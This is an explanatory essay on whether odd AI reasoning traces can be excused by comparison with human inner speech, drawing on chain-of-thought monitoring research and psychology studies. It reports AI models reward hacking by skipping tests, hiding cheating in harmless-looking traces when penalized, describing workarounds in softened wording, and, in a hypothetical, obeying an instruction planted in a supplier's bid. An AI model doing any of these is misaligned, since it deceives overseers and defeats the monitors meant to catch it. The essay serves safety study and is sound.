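# What human inner speech research implies for judging whether AI reasoning traces are normal

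## What is a reasoning trace, and why does it matter whether it looks normal?

A reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought, is the text an AI language model writes while it works on a problem, before it gives its answer. Getting models to write out their steps goes back to 2020, when early users of GPT-3 found that it got most simple multiplication problems wrong but could solve them if prompted to work through the steps in writing. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to write out such steps without being prompted to.

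Safety researchers care about reasoning traces because they can read them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that a system that "thinks" in human language offers a rare chance to look for an intention to misbehave. They added that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the chance may not last.

Much of the text in reasoning traces resembles a student's rough working, but some of it is clipped, full of private jargon or close to gibberish. People often offer the reassurance that human thought would look no better printed out, since people also think in fragments and nobody worries about that. Testing this claim requires a clear idea of what a trace is and some knowledge of human inner speech, the experience of silently using language in one's own mind.

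### How a model produces a trace

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces both the reasoning trace and the answer that follows it.

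Because every token goes back in as input, the trace can serve as scratch paper. A model multiplying 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68. Both numbers are then in the text, and the model only has to add them. The words also influence what follows. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe a coding agent that has to make a set of software tests pass. If its trace already contains the words "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests", cheating is probably a more natural continuation than honest work, or in their notation p(hack | trace) > p(genuine fix | trace).

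A trace still shows only part of what the model computes. The model runs many layers of arithmetic to produce each token, and the reader sees only the token. If a problem is easy enough, the model can solve it within those layers without writing out any reasoning, and the range of such problems is growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models with its trace switched off. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle this way has grown about tenfold. Astra's design may be part of the reason. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) says that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times, which allows more computation between visible tokens.

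### What training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing. They then use outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check scores each final result (for example, whether the number is right or the tests pass), and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future.

The wording of an attempt counts for little in how training scores it. In one common scheme, each attempt's value is its own score minus the average score of all attempts at that problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and two are right and score 1 while six are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is worth +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Up to a scaling factor, training applies that value to every token in the attempt, so a token that solved the problem and a token that did nothing are reinforced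 equally. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, compares this to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and then wears them to every big game.

Baker and colleagues argue that traces are readable because the model learned from human text, so the chains of thought most useful for reaching a right answer will probably be in human language too, and training will reinforce them. This is plausible and fits most of what they saw. But it means that readability is carried over from the first stage of training, and a reward for results doesn't require the model to keep it.

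Developers can add such a rule. DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping its trace in one language, which slightly reduced performance, according to a passage from the company's paper that a commenter quotes under 1a3orn's essay. Rewarding what the trace contains is riskier. When Baker and colleagues penalized an agent for traces that revealed cheating, the agent at first improved, but with more training it kept cheating and wrote traces that looked harmless. This is the main reason not to reward or penalize the content of traces during training, and OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's.

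### Who reads traces, and which version

Most readers of traces are other models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system: probes on the model's internal activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people. Such monitors look for sabotage, deliberate underperformance in tests, and reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the task. Outside evaluators also look for remarks suggesting that a model knows it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in about half of Astra's traces at the highest effort setting.

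The best argument for reading traces is a comparison that Baker and colleagues ran during the training of one of OpenAI's models. The model had discovered two tricks, quitting the program before all the tests had run and skipping tests outright. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60 percent of these cases. The same monitor caught 95 percent when it could also read the trace, with slightly more false alarms. So we would lose a good deal if traces stopped being informative.

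Ordinary users rarely see raw reasoning traces. As the cryptographer's blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains, what ChatGPT displays as its thinking is a summary, and the company withholds the raw trace. One safety argument for this is that the developer has less reason to train the raw text to be presentable if users never see it. However, a summary can drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Someone who has read only summaries will therefore find almost any raw trace odd.

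### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Whether an odd trace is a problem depends on what its reader needs from it.

Legibility is how well a given reader can follow the trace. In the scoring instructions of *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), that reader is a typical person without help, and legibility is separate from the quality of the reasoning, so a muddled argument can be perfectly legible. Another score measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed. A trace in the wrong language can get zero for legibility and full marks for completeness.

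A reasoning trace is faithful to the extent that it states the considerations that actually produced the answer. Nobody can establish faithfulness by reading the trace alone, because it depends on how the text relates to the computation behind it.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can use the trace to detect or predict a behaviour of interest. Li and colleagues make this testable by requiring a given kind of monitor to beat a simple baseline on unseen cases. The same trace may therefore be monitorable for one monitor or question but useless for another.

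Suppose a hospital has a model choose a supplier, and its only rule is to pick the lowest bidder that can deliver by Friday. Arden bids 40,000 but cannot deliver until Monday. Brook bids 46,000 and Corvo bids 52,000, and both can deliver on Thursday. The right choice is Brook. A monitor reads only the model's reasoning trace and must judge whether the model followed the rule.

Suppose the trace reads "ard 40 mon no no. brk 46 thu ok lattice ok. crv 52 over brk. brk." A hospital manager would struggle to read it, but that is its only problem. It contains every consideration that determined the decision, and a monitor familiar with this style can tell that the model followed the rule.

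Now suppose the trace reads: "Arden is too late. Of the other two, Brook is cheaper, so I choose Brook." In fact, the model would have picked Brook at any price because an earlier message praised the firm, so the price comparison didn't affect the choice. The trace is fluent, and the monitor correctly concludes that the choice obeys the rule, but the trace is still unfaithful. A monitor checking something else, for example whether praise sways this model, would get the wrong answer.

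In a third version, the model breaks the rule and writes, "Arden cannot deliver by Friday. Brook and Corvo both can. I choose Corvo." Each sentence is true and contributed to the choice, but the trace leaves out the line that tipped it, an instruction in Corvo's bid telling AI purchasing agents to prefer Corvo. The trace also gives no prices, so the monitor has no grounds to object, and monitorability has failed. Whether faithfulness has also failed depends on how strictly one defines it. The stated reasons are real, but Baker and colleagues call a trace fully faithful only if it omits no significant part of the underlying reasoning, and this trace omits the instruction.

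Both readable failures have counterparts in practice. OpenAI found that deliberately changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers on one set of health questions, while the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. But most of Astra's overall decline in monitorability came from traces that were shorter, sometimes empty, and often lacked the evidence a monitor needed.

A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim in the analysis that stray null characters would make a program copy too much text into too small a space. The claim is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The jury's verdicts on the main model's analyses were right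 42 percent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53 percent of the time.

Fluency is weak evidence that nothing is wrong with a trace. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a trace can become useless for monitoring. A model may invent reasons for an answer it has already chosen, hide information inside text that seems readable, or stop writing down its real reasoning. At least the first two can produce ordinary prose.

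### The argument from inner speech

The reassurance about strange traces turns up mostly in informal discussion. Under 1a3orn's essay a reader named Adele Lopez reports chanting "math math math" inwardly to get into the right frame of mind, and suggests that models may use odd tokens in a similar way. The essay itself observes that people have a private place in which to be incoherent, whereas a model has only its tokens. Written out with its premises, the argument goes like this:

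1. Human inner speech is often fragmentary and partly wordless.
2. Reasoning traces are like human inner speech.
3. So fragmentary traces are normal.
4. What is normal is no cause for alarm.
5. So fragmentary traces are no cause for alarm.

The first premise is a factual claim about people, and psychologists have methods for checking it. The argument rests mostly on the second, and whether that one holds depends largely on what kind of likeness is meant. *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, by the philosopher Buckner, explores whether language models could play some of the roles that inner speech plays in children's development and adult problem-solving. That is a likeness of function, which doesn't require a likeness of style. Introspection doesn't settle the matter either. In the same discussion, 1a3orn reports thinking almost entirely in terms that other people would understand, and takes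 a slide into private language as a sign that the thought is "unclear and likely wrong".

Even if we grant both premises, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because "normal" means common in step 3 and has to mean harmless in step 4. The two test-dodging tricks that Baker and colleagues caught were common, affecting nearly every environment in that training run at their height, but they were still cheating. A trace that switches to French for two lines of algebra may be very unusual for its model and not indicate a problem.

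"Common" also has to be defined relative to a population. Studies of inner speech can show how often people think in fragments, but not how often a particular model writes in them. That rate has to be measured separately, and it can change from one version to the next. If last year's model wrote full sentences and this year's writes fragments, the fragments are a departure for that family of models, even if they would be ordinary in human inner speech.

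A reasoning trace can be innocent, in the sense that the model has nothing to hide, without being harmless to those who rely on reading it. A person's clipped inner speech doesn't raise this problem, because nobody else relies on reading it. OpenAI found that, on a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas the previous model more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as necessarily deliberate concealment, but the softer wording still made the workaround harder for the monitor to recognize.

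## How fragmentary and how wordless is human inner speech?

The evidence only partly supports the claim that human inner speech is often fragmentary and partly wordless, which is the starting point for reassurance about strange AI reasoning traces. Much human thought seems to involve no words. But when researchers catch people talking to themselves silently, the words mostly form full sentences. The belief that inner speech is normally clipped comes more from a theory than from observation.

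### Vygotsky's theory

The theory comes from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist whose book on thought and language appeared in 1934. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, had held that inner speech is just talk that has faded to a whisper and then to silence. Vygotsky believed that speech also changes its form as it moves inward. A child first uses language with other people, as when a parent asks where the next piece of a puzzle goes. Later the child asks the same question aloud while doing the puzzle alone, which psychologists call private speech. Eventually the child asks it silently. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's *Inner Speech* (2015), private speech starts at about age two or three and peaks at about five. It then declines as signs of inner speech increase, although some people still talk to themselves aloud as adults.

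Vygotsky called it a law of inner speech that the subject of a sentence drops out and only the predicate remains. He attributed this to the speaker and listener being the same person. Someone looking for their keys can think "kitchen table" without mentioning the keys, because they already know what they are looking for.

He also described three changes in meaning. A word's private sense for the thinker comes to matter more than its public definition. Words fuse into hybrids that stand for complex ideas, which he called agglutination. Single words also take on associations they don't normally carry, which is the infusion of sense. In Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's example, "interview" can carry worry, hope and the need to prepare as well as the appointment itself. All three changes seem to have counterparts in reasoning traces, so it matters whether anyone has observed them in people.

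Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist at Durham University, used Vygotsky's theory to propose two forms of inner speech. Expanded inner speech keeps much of the sound and turn-taking of a conversation. Condensed inner speech has lost most of the sound and grammar, and at its extreme becomes what Vygotsky called "thinking in pure meanings". He proposed that the condensed form is the default, and that people shift to the expanded form under stress or when a problem gets difficult.

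Some findings fit this. Researchers have recorded children's private speech and found some of the abbreviation that Vygotsky expected. Children also talk to themselves more when a task is harder. In one experiment, adults heard a conversation between a fast talker and a slow one, then silently read passages they believed the two had written. They read difficult passages at the supposed author's pace, as if hearing the voice, but only people with strong mental imagery did so with easy passages. Fernyhough and Borghi add in their 2023 review, *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, that long-distance runners' self-talk gets shorter and more repetitive when the pressure is low.

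These results suggest that inner speech becomes fuller or more vivid when people need it. But to learn what it is like most of the time, researchers have to find a way to observe it in ordinary life.

### How often people think in words

The easiest way to study inner speech is to ask people about it. Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, had 260 students mark on a line how often they talk to themselves in an inner voice, and how much of their inner experience is in words. The average was 68 percent. But such answers are general impressions of something that most people have never tried to observe carefully.

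Researchers can avoid relying on people's general impressions of their inner speech by interrupting them at random. In an early study of this kind, Klinger and Cox (1987–88) gave students a pager and a short questionnaire to complete at each alert. The students reported interior monologue in about three quarters of the samples. However, they had been told to report what had been going through their heads, from the most recent thought back to the earliest they could remember well. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, object that a student who had no words in mind when the pager went off could still have counted inner speech from some time earlier.

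Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, developed a stricter method called Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES). Participants carry a beeper that sounds about six times a day. At each beep, they jot down whatever was in their experience at the last moment before it. Within a day, interviewers go through each moment with them and ask what they meant by phrases such as "I was saying to myself". They ask whether there were words, which words they were, and whether the person was speaking or hearing them. This is repeated over several days, and researchers usually discard the first day's samples because people need practice.

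In 2008 Heavey and Hurlburt used DES to collect about ten samples from each of 30 students, whom they chose to represent a larger group of 407. The students were speaking inwardly in 26 percent of the samples. When Hurlburt and colleagues added a second study of 21 people, the average fell to 23 percent.

People can be very wrong about how much they talk to themselves. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2015), in *What goes on in the resting-state?*, sampled five people's inner experience in everyday life and again in a brain scanner. At the start, one of them, "Jane", estimated that she talked to herself 90 percent of the time on one questionnaire and 95 percent on another. The researchers counted every sample with even a hint of a word, including words she heard rather than spoke, and found words in 14 percent of her everyday samples and 25 percent of her scanner samples. Inner speaking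 in the strict sense occurred in 8 and 14 percent, respectively. By the end of the study, she had lowered her estimate to 22.5 percent.

Jane had only a dozen usable everyday samples, so 14 percent amounts to one or two moments. Her 36 scanner samples are better evidence, and they also show that her first estimate was far too high. Three of the other participants also guessed too high, but another guessed 20 percent and was speaking inwardly in 39 percent of scanner samples.

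The interviews may change what people report. Jane's new estimate might come from better observation, or she might have learned to sort her experience the way the interviewers do. But a direct question can also suggest an answer. Hurlburt (2018) compares two studies of people reading silently. In one, readers heard a beep and were asked whether they had just experienced inner speech, and about 59 percent said yes. In the other, readers trained in DES described their experience without that prompt and almost never mentioned speaking the text inwardly.

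The same activity can look mostly verbal or hardly verbal at all, depending on how researchers ask about it. Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES) seems the better guide to how often inner speech occurs, because it ties each report to a single moment and checks what the person meant. Its estimate that inner speech occurs in roughly a quarter of sampled moments comes mainly from American students, and nobody knows how well it holds elsewhere.

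### Thinking without words

People may be talking to themselves in only a quarter of moments. Much of the rest consists of mental images, feelings, and attention to sensations such as the colour of a phone case, which are not thinking in any ordinary sense. But DES participants also report what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, in which they have a definite thought without experiencing words, images or any other symbols.

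One participant, Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would drive his car or his pickup truck that afternoon. She was sure she was thinking this, but she had no words for it in mind and no picture of Julio or his vehicles. In Heavey and Hurlburt's 2008 study, such thoughts occurred in 22 percent of samples, nearly as often as inner speaking. Jane had them in 25 percent of her everyday samples and 39 percent of her scanner samples.

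Many people doubt that unsymbolized thinking is possible, including, at first, many of those who turn out to do it often. Hurlburt and colleagues think that untrained people commonly report it as inner speech, which would help explain the high figures from questionnaires. But this can't fully explain them, because Heavey and colleagues' questionnaire also covered unsymbolized thinking, images, feelings and sensations, and the students' estimates were well above the DES figures for every one of them. The students' five average estimates add up to 308 percent, compared with 130 percent in the 2008 study. Experiences can overlap, so neither total has to be 100, but people seem to overestimate how often they have whatever experience they are asked about.

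The philosophers Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suggest how wordless thoughts might arise. In their theory, a speaker first forms an intention to express some meaning, then finds the words, then sends commands to the mouth. Abandoning the process at the last step results in inner speech, while abandoning it before finding the words results in an unsymbolized thought. Gregory (2018), in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, finds a link of this kind plausible but sees a gap in the explanation. At the early stage, the brain predicts an event, the expressing of a thought, so a speaker who stops there should become conscious of that event, but people like Abigail describe only the thought.

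How condensed we should consider inner speech depends on whether such thoughts are a kind of unfinished speech.

### Is inner speech condensed?

The main evidence that inner speech is fragmentary comes from the Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire (VISQ), which McCarthy-Jones and Fernyhough designed in 2011 with Vygotsky's theory in mind. It has 18 statements, which people rate from 1 ("certainly does not apply to me") to 6 ("certainly applies to me"). Some concern condensation, such as thinking in "brief phrases and single words rather than full sentences".

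In Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review, only 36.1 percent of responses indicated any condensed inner speech, compared with 77.2 percent for inner speech that resembles a dialogue and 82.5 percent for inner speech that judges or motivates. The 36.1 percent reflects how many people think the description fits them at all, not how much of their inner speech is condensed.

In *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) compared the questionnaire with answers prompted by phone alerts. Fifty-one students completed the VISQ, then answered short questions at two random times a day for two weeks. The average condensation score was 15.2 out of 30 on the questionnaire and 12.7 from the alerts. The scale has five items, so these averages are about 3.0 and 2.5 per item, where 3 means "if anything, slightly does not apply to me".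 The typical student therefore leaned towards denying that their inner speech was condensed, both in general and in the moment.

Still, students who scored high for condensation on one measure tended to score high on the other. The correlation was 0.69, the highest for any of the four scales, while for evaluative inner speech it was close to zero. People therefore seem to differ quite consistently in how condensed they believe their thinking is. It is less certain what they are reporting, because someone having a wordless thought could reasonably agree with the phone item, "My thinking was shortened compared to my normal, out-loud speech".

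The DES researchers disagree with Vygotsky more sharply. Hurlburt and colleagues report that inner speaking is generally in complete sentences, and in the same kinds of words the person would use aloud. Typical examples are "My pinky toe is ugly" and "This year can still be better". They also report fragments, such as when a participant named Angela drove past a Thai restaurant she had never noticed and said "Thai food!" to herself. But this reverses Vygotsky's law, since she named the subject and left out what she thought about it. The researchers conclude that condensation is "relatively uncommon".

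Inner speech occasionally takes stranger forms. A person may say "I'd like a" and "with cream cheese" to themselves, with a pause where "bagel" belongs. Some people have the sense and rhythm of speaking without any words. One man was saying "37" to himself and had no idea what it referred to. These cases offer a human precedent for a baffling line in a reasoning trace, but they are exceptions.

The finding that people use their ordinary words in inner speech does not support agglutination, one of the changes in meaning Vygotsky described. There is more support for another, the infusion of sense. Angela understood her two words as a welcome discovery, which is more than the words literally mean. But Hurlburt and colleagues point out that speech aloud works the same way, so this may not be unique to inner speech.

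The DES case has a serious weakness, because nobody has counted how often inner speech is condensed. Hurlburt and colleagues give percentages for how often people speak inwardly, but the claim that condensed speech is "relatively uncommon" rests on the impression of very experienced observers. Their samples came from many different groups, including students, veterans and people with depression, and they say that these groups don't represent any larger population.

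Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2014), in *More than one voice*, replied with several reasons why DES might miss condensed speech. Participants arrive with ideas about what inner speech can be, and they may not report it as condensed if nobody has told them it can be. DES also relies on people saying which words they experienced, and memory for exact wording is poor, so some real inner speech may go uncounted because the person has forgotten the words. One could add that poor memory might make fragments look complete. If only the gist survives until the interview, a person may supply the missing grammar without noticing.

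Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's most important point is that what Hurlburt classifies as something other than speech can also count as highly condensed inner speech. According to Vygotsky, inner speech at its most condensed has no experienced words left in it, so a report of it would be indistinguishable from a report of unsymbolized thinking.

In the 2008 study, inner speaking occurred in 26 percent of samples and unsymbolized thinking in 22 percent. If all the unsymbolized thinking is condensed speech, people use inner speech in up to 48 percent of moments, and nearly half of that speech has no words. If none of it is, condensed speech is some small part of the 26 percent. More interviews can't settle which is right, because both sides expect Abigail to report the same thing. That would take evidence about whether she uses her language system while she wonders about the truck.

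Some inner speech is condensed, but research has not yet established that inner speech is condensed in general. Fernyhough and Borghi, who are sympathetic to Vygotsky, acknowledge that DES studies have not always strongly supported condensation. The claim that condensation is the default looks especially doubtful. Fernyhough's theory would lead us to expect condensed speech in undemanding moments, but most of the remarks about toes and restaurants, which come from such moments, are sentences.

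Inner speech can also be reduced by losing its sound. Oppenheim and Dell had people recite tongue-twisters silently and report their own slips. The slips tended to produce real words, as they do aloud, but people did not report the usual confusions between similar sounds, such as "reef" for "leaf". Those confusions returned when participants silently mouthed the words. Other researchers have found sound confusions in inner speech as well, so the result is disputed. *Inner Speech Engages the Speech Motor System in a Graded Manner* (Slivac, Schroën and Trettenbrein, 2026) presents recordings of facial muscle activity as evidence that the involvement of the speech muscles is a matter of degree. This kind of reduction hardly matters for a comparison with written traces, because a sentence that has lost its sound would look normal written down.

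### Four thousand words a minute

Inner speech may be highly compressed. In 1990, Rodney Korba estimated its rate as equivalent to about 4,000 words a minute, compared with around 150 for ordinary talk. Korba had people solve short verbal problems in their heads and then spell out in full the reasoning they had used. He based the estimate on the number of words in the full version and the time the silent solution took.

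The figure of 4,000 words a minute is based on the words in the later explanation. Suppose someone solves a problem in three seconds and needs 200 words to explain how. The method gives 4,000 words a minute whether all 200 words, ten of them, or none went through the person's mind. It therefore can't distinguish very condensed speech from a wordless thought that the person put into words afterwards.

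When people say whole sentences to themselves, they do it at close to the speed of ordinary speech. For *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) had 20 adults make up sentences silently and aloud and time themselves. Inner speech was only slightly faster, which Netsell and colleagues attributed to not having to move the mouth. Self-timing is a crude measure, and people's sense of speed can mislead them. One of Hurlburt's participants thought "What a jerk! I hope I never see that idiot again!" in the time it took to slam a book shut, and the thought seemed to him to go at a normal pace. But only an enormous timing error could explain the gap between Netsell and colleagues' result and Korba's number.

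### Blocking the inner voice

Most of the evidence so far depends on people's reports of their own experience. Psychologists can also interfere with inner speech and see what gets worse. Usually, participants repeat something simple aloud, such as the days of the week, while doing another task. This occupies the mechanisms they would use for silent speech. Because doing any two things at once is distracting, a good experiment also includes a condition in which people tap a foot or a pattern instead of speaking.

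Blocking inner speech reliably harms memory for lists of words, which people normally remember by repeating them silently. It also slows people down when they alternate between tasks, such as adding and subtracting, and have to remember which comes next. Most of this slowdown disappears if a clear cue on the screen shows them what to do. In one experiment, the cue was either a whole word, such as "SHAPE", or just its first letter. Blocking inner speech made switching harder only when people saw the single letter and had to fill in the rest themselves.

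The evidence that inner speech helps is weaker for harder thinking. On puzzles that involve planning a series of moves, one study found that adults needed more moves when they couldn't talk to themselves, but another found no effect. Repeating words aloud generally disrupts logical reasoning no more than a spatial distraction does, even when the reasoning is about verbal statements. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough conclude in their review that inner speech does not appear necessary for logical reasoning.

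This fits the DES picture, in which much thinking happens without words. But it doesn't prove that language plays no part, because repeating the days of the week mainly occupies the mechanism for producing speech. If Fernyhough is right that inner speech can lose its sound and still be a form of language, the most condensed kind might continue unaffected. The method is good for finding out what inner speech helps with, but it provides little evidence about whether inner speech uses sentences or fragments.

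### People who report no inner voice

Individuals vary widely around the 26 percent average. One DES participant, Fayth, was speaking inwardly at 17 of her 18 beeps. Among Heavey and Hurlburt's 30 students, inner speaking ranged from 0 to 75 percent of samples, and five students had none.

That isn't enough to show that those five never speak inwardly, since some may just do so infrequently. Each person gave about ten samples. Someone who speaks inwardly a fifth of the time has about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of not doing so in any of ten samples. For someone who does so a tenth of the time, the chance is 35 percent.

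In a 2024 study, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan tested people who report little inner speech, and proposed the name "anendophasia" for the lack of an inner voice. Lupyan had already given 1,037 people a questionnaire about how they think, according to Scientific American. He and Nedergaard recruited 47 people with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores, roughly the top and bottom fifths, and gave them four tasks. The low scorers remembered fewer words from short lists and had more trouble judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, and their perception of categories was no different.

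The result for task switching is the most interesting, because blocking inner speech does make task switching harder. Nedergaard and Lupyan had considered whether people who don't normally use an inner voice might learn other ways of keeping track. If so, suddenly losing the inner voice would only hurt people who usually rely on it.

A score in the bottom fifth doesn't mean that someone has no inner voice, and it comes from the kind of questionnaire that Jane got so wrong. *Response*, a reply from the DES side, quotes the psychologist Schlinger's earlier, more general objection to Hurlburt's work, that people who report little self-talk may do as much of it as anyone but never have learned to recognize it. The memory and rhyming results count against this. If low scorers differed from other people only in what they notice, there would be no obvious reason for them to do worse at the tasks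 where a silent voice is most useful. So some people probably use inner speech much less than others, but nobody has yet shown that anyone goes entirely without it.

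## Is inner speech the right human comparison?

Inner speech is hard to compare with a reasoning trace because nobody has a transcript of it. Even the most careful sampling studies rely on people describing a moment that has already passed. But people also express their thinking in forms that others can record or read. Young children talk to themselves while they play, volunteers in psychology experiments think aloud into a microphone, and most people write notes when working out something complicated.

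These records differ in ways that matter for the comparison. Someone may capture the words as they come or reconstruct them afterwards, and the thinker may or may not expect an audience. The thinker may also need the words to carry results from one step to the next, as a model multiplying 17 by 24 needs the 340 it wrote down for 17 × 20.

| | Recorded or reconstructed? | Is there an expected audience? | Does the thinker need it to carry results forward? |
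|---|---|---|---|
| Inner speech | Reconstructed from the person's report | No | Sometimes, as when silently repeating a list |
| Private speech | Recorded | No, though adults may overhear | A little, alongside memory and the toys in view |
| Think-aloud protocol | Recorded | A researcher, who asks the person not to explain | Hardly, since people do about as well in silence |
| Rough notes | Recorded by the thinker | Usually just the writer, later on | Yes |
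| Reasoning trace | Recorded exactly | Monitors, but a reward for results takes no account of them | Yes, on problems too long to solve without writing |

Rough notes match a trace best on these points, but most studies that compare human and model reasoning use think-aloud recordings.

### What people can report while they think

Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out the standard theory of think-aloud protocols in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They proposed that people can voice whatever they are paying attention to at that moment, which the theory equates with the contents of short-term memory. A thought that is already in words can go straight into speech (Level 1). For an image or another wordless thought, the person has to find words first (Level 2). Neither kind of report should change the course of the thinking. But if a researcher asks for reasons, or only for certain kinds of thought, people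 have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored (Level 3), and that can change how they think.

This theory predicts gaps in what people report, because mental steps become automatic with practice and leave fewer intermediate results to report. If a researcher asks about those steps anyway, people have to infer what they must have done, and Ericsson and Simon attribute many inaccurate reports to this inference.

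They also did not assume that people describe their own thinking correctly. If someone says they solved a problem by setting subgoals, that is weak evidence, because a person could say this without remembering a single subgoal. The report is much stronger evidence if they immediately name a subgoal that fits both the problem and the other evidence of how they solved it. A monitor could likewise give more weight to a specific intermediate result in a reasoning trace than to a general remark about method.

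*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) reports that people who think aloud, merely voicing their thoughts, go through the same sequence of thoughts as people working silently. But people who explain their thinking to someone else often perform differently, and mostly better. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people who explain their thinking choose more orderly strategies because these are easier to communicate.

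Fox, Ericsson and Best's 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes what they do. Because Ericsson was testing his own theory, a large check by other researchers is useful. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without instructions to talk. On the same problems, the talkers were right 49 percent of the time and the others 53 percent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). The talkers also took longer, averaging 125 seconds compared with 118. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking didn't change how people approached them.

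The comparison group had only 60 people, so talking may still reduce accuracy somewhat. Some other experiments have found that it makes people worse at recognizing faces and at solving puzzles that require sudden insight. But on most tasks the effect seems to be small. If people do nearly as well without speaking, their words are mostly a by-product of their thinking, whereas the written steps in a model's reasoning trace can be an essential part of the process, as they were for GPT-3's multiplication.

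### What the transcripts look like

Ericsson and Simon recommend warming people up with a task such as multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads. Their 1998 paper gives examples of what people say: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". Anyone who knows long multiplication can fill in the missing steps. Six times 4 is 24, so the person carries the 2. Six times 2 is 12, and adding the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 144. Then 30 times 24 is 720, and the total is 864.

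People thinking aloud mostly speak in phrases and incomplete sentences. They pause, leave out steps, and rarely correct their slips. To interpret a transcript, researchers first work out the ways a person could solve the task, then check which of these the fragments fit. A reader who knows the task can therefore follow such a transcript fairly well, even if it would baffle anyone else.

In a study by Wurgaft and colleagues, software reminded people to talk if they had been too quiet over a 20-second stretch. The researchers still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 attempts, almost a fifth, because the recording contained nothing relevant to the game. Saying nothing relevant is therefore fairly normal for people who have agreed to think aloud, but a monitor still can't learn anything from an empty reasoning trace.

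Ericsson and Simon thought these fragments matched Vygotsky's description of inner speech as disconnected and incomplete, although they noted that Vygotsky apparently never tried to record it in adults. But studies using Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES) have found that people who are speaking inwardly mostly use full sentences. Both observations could be accurate, because someone who says "seven twenty" may have had no words in mind until the researcher asked them to talk. The transcript would then be a partial translation of a wordless thought and would not show that the person's inner speech was fragmentary.

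Think-aloud research supports the reassurance about strange traces in one way. Researchers tell participants not to explain their thoughts, because explaining can change the thinking the researchers want to record. A person's rough record can therefore be more accurate than a fluent one. But researchers get accurate records through careful instructions and practice, and they can check them against how people perform when working silently. A rough AI reasoning trace lacks these safeguards, so it may not be accurate.

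### Human transcripts and model text side by side

Two recent studies compare think-aloud recordings with text from language models. In both, the people are messier than the models.

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's last remark and asked it to produce the next one, thinking aloud as a novice would. After a student said "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and went through the whole problem. It did much the same after a student said "Let's get the second hint". The model's remarks stayed much closer in meaning to what came before than the students' own next remarks did. Giving the model more information about the problem made this difference larger.

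Borchers and colleagues think this is mainly because the model learned from polished solutions by experts and doesn't have the limited working memory that makes people pause and break off. However, GPT-4.1 was playing a student, with very little instruction on how students talk. Its reasoning might look different if it were solving a hard problem without playing a role.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares human and AI reasoning more directly. It uses 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems that need no special knowledge, and 450 reasoning traces from 15 openly available models on the same problems. One problem concerns a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant talked it through in 285 words, starting with "so what i think is happening" and then explaining why slow replies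 hurt. Olmo-3-7B, a small model, reached the same diagnosis in 744 words, listing the facts and possible explanations as an outside consultant would.

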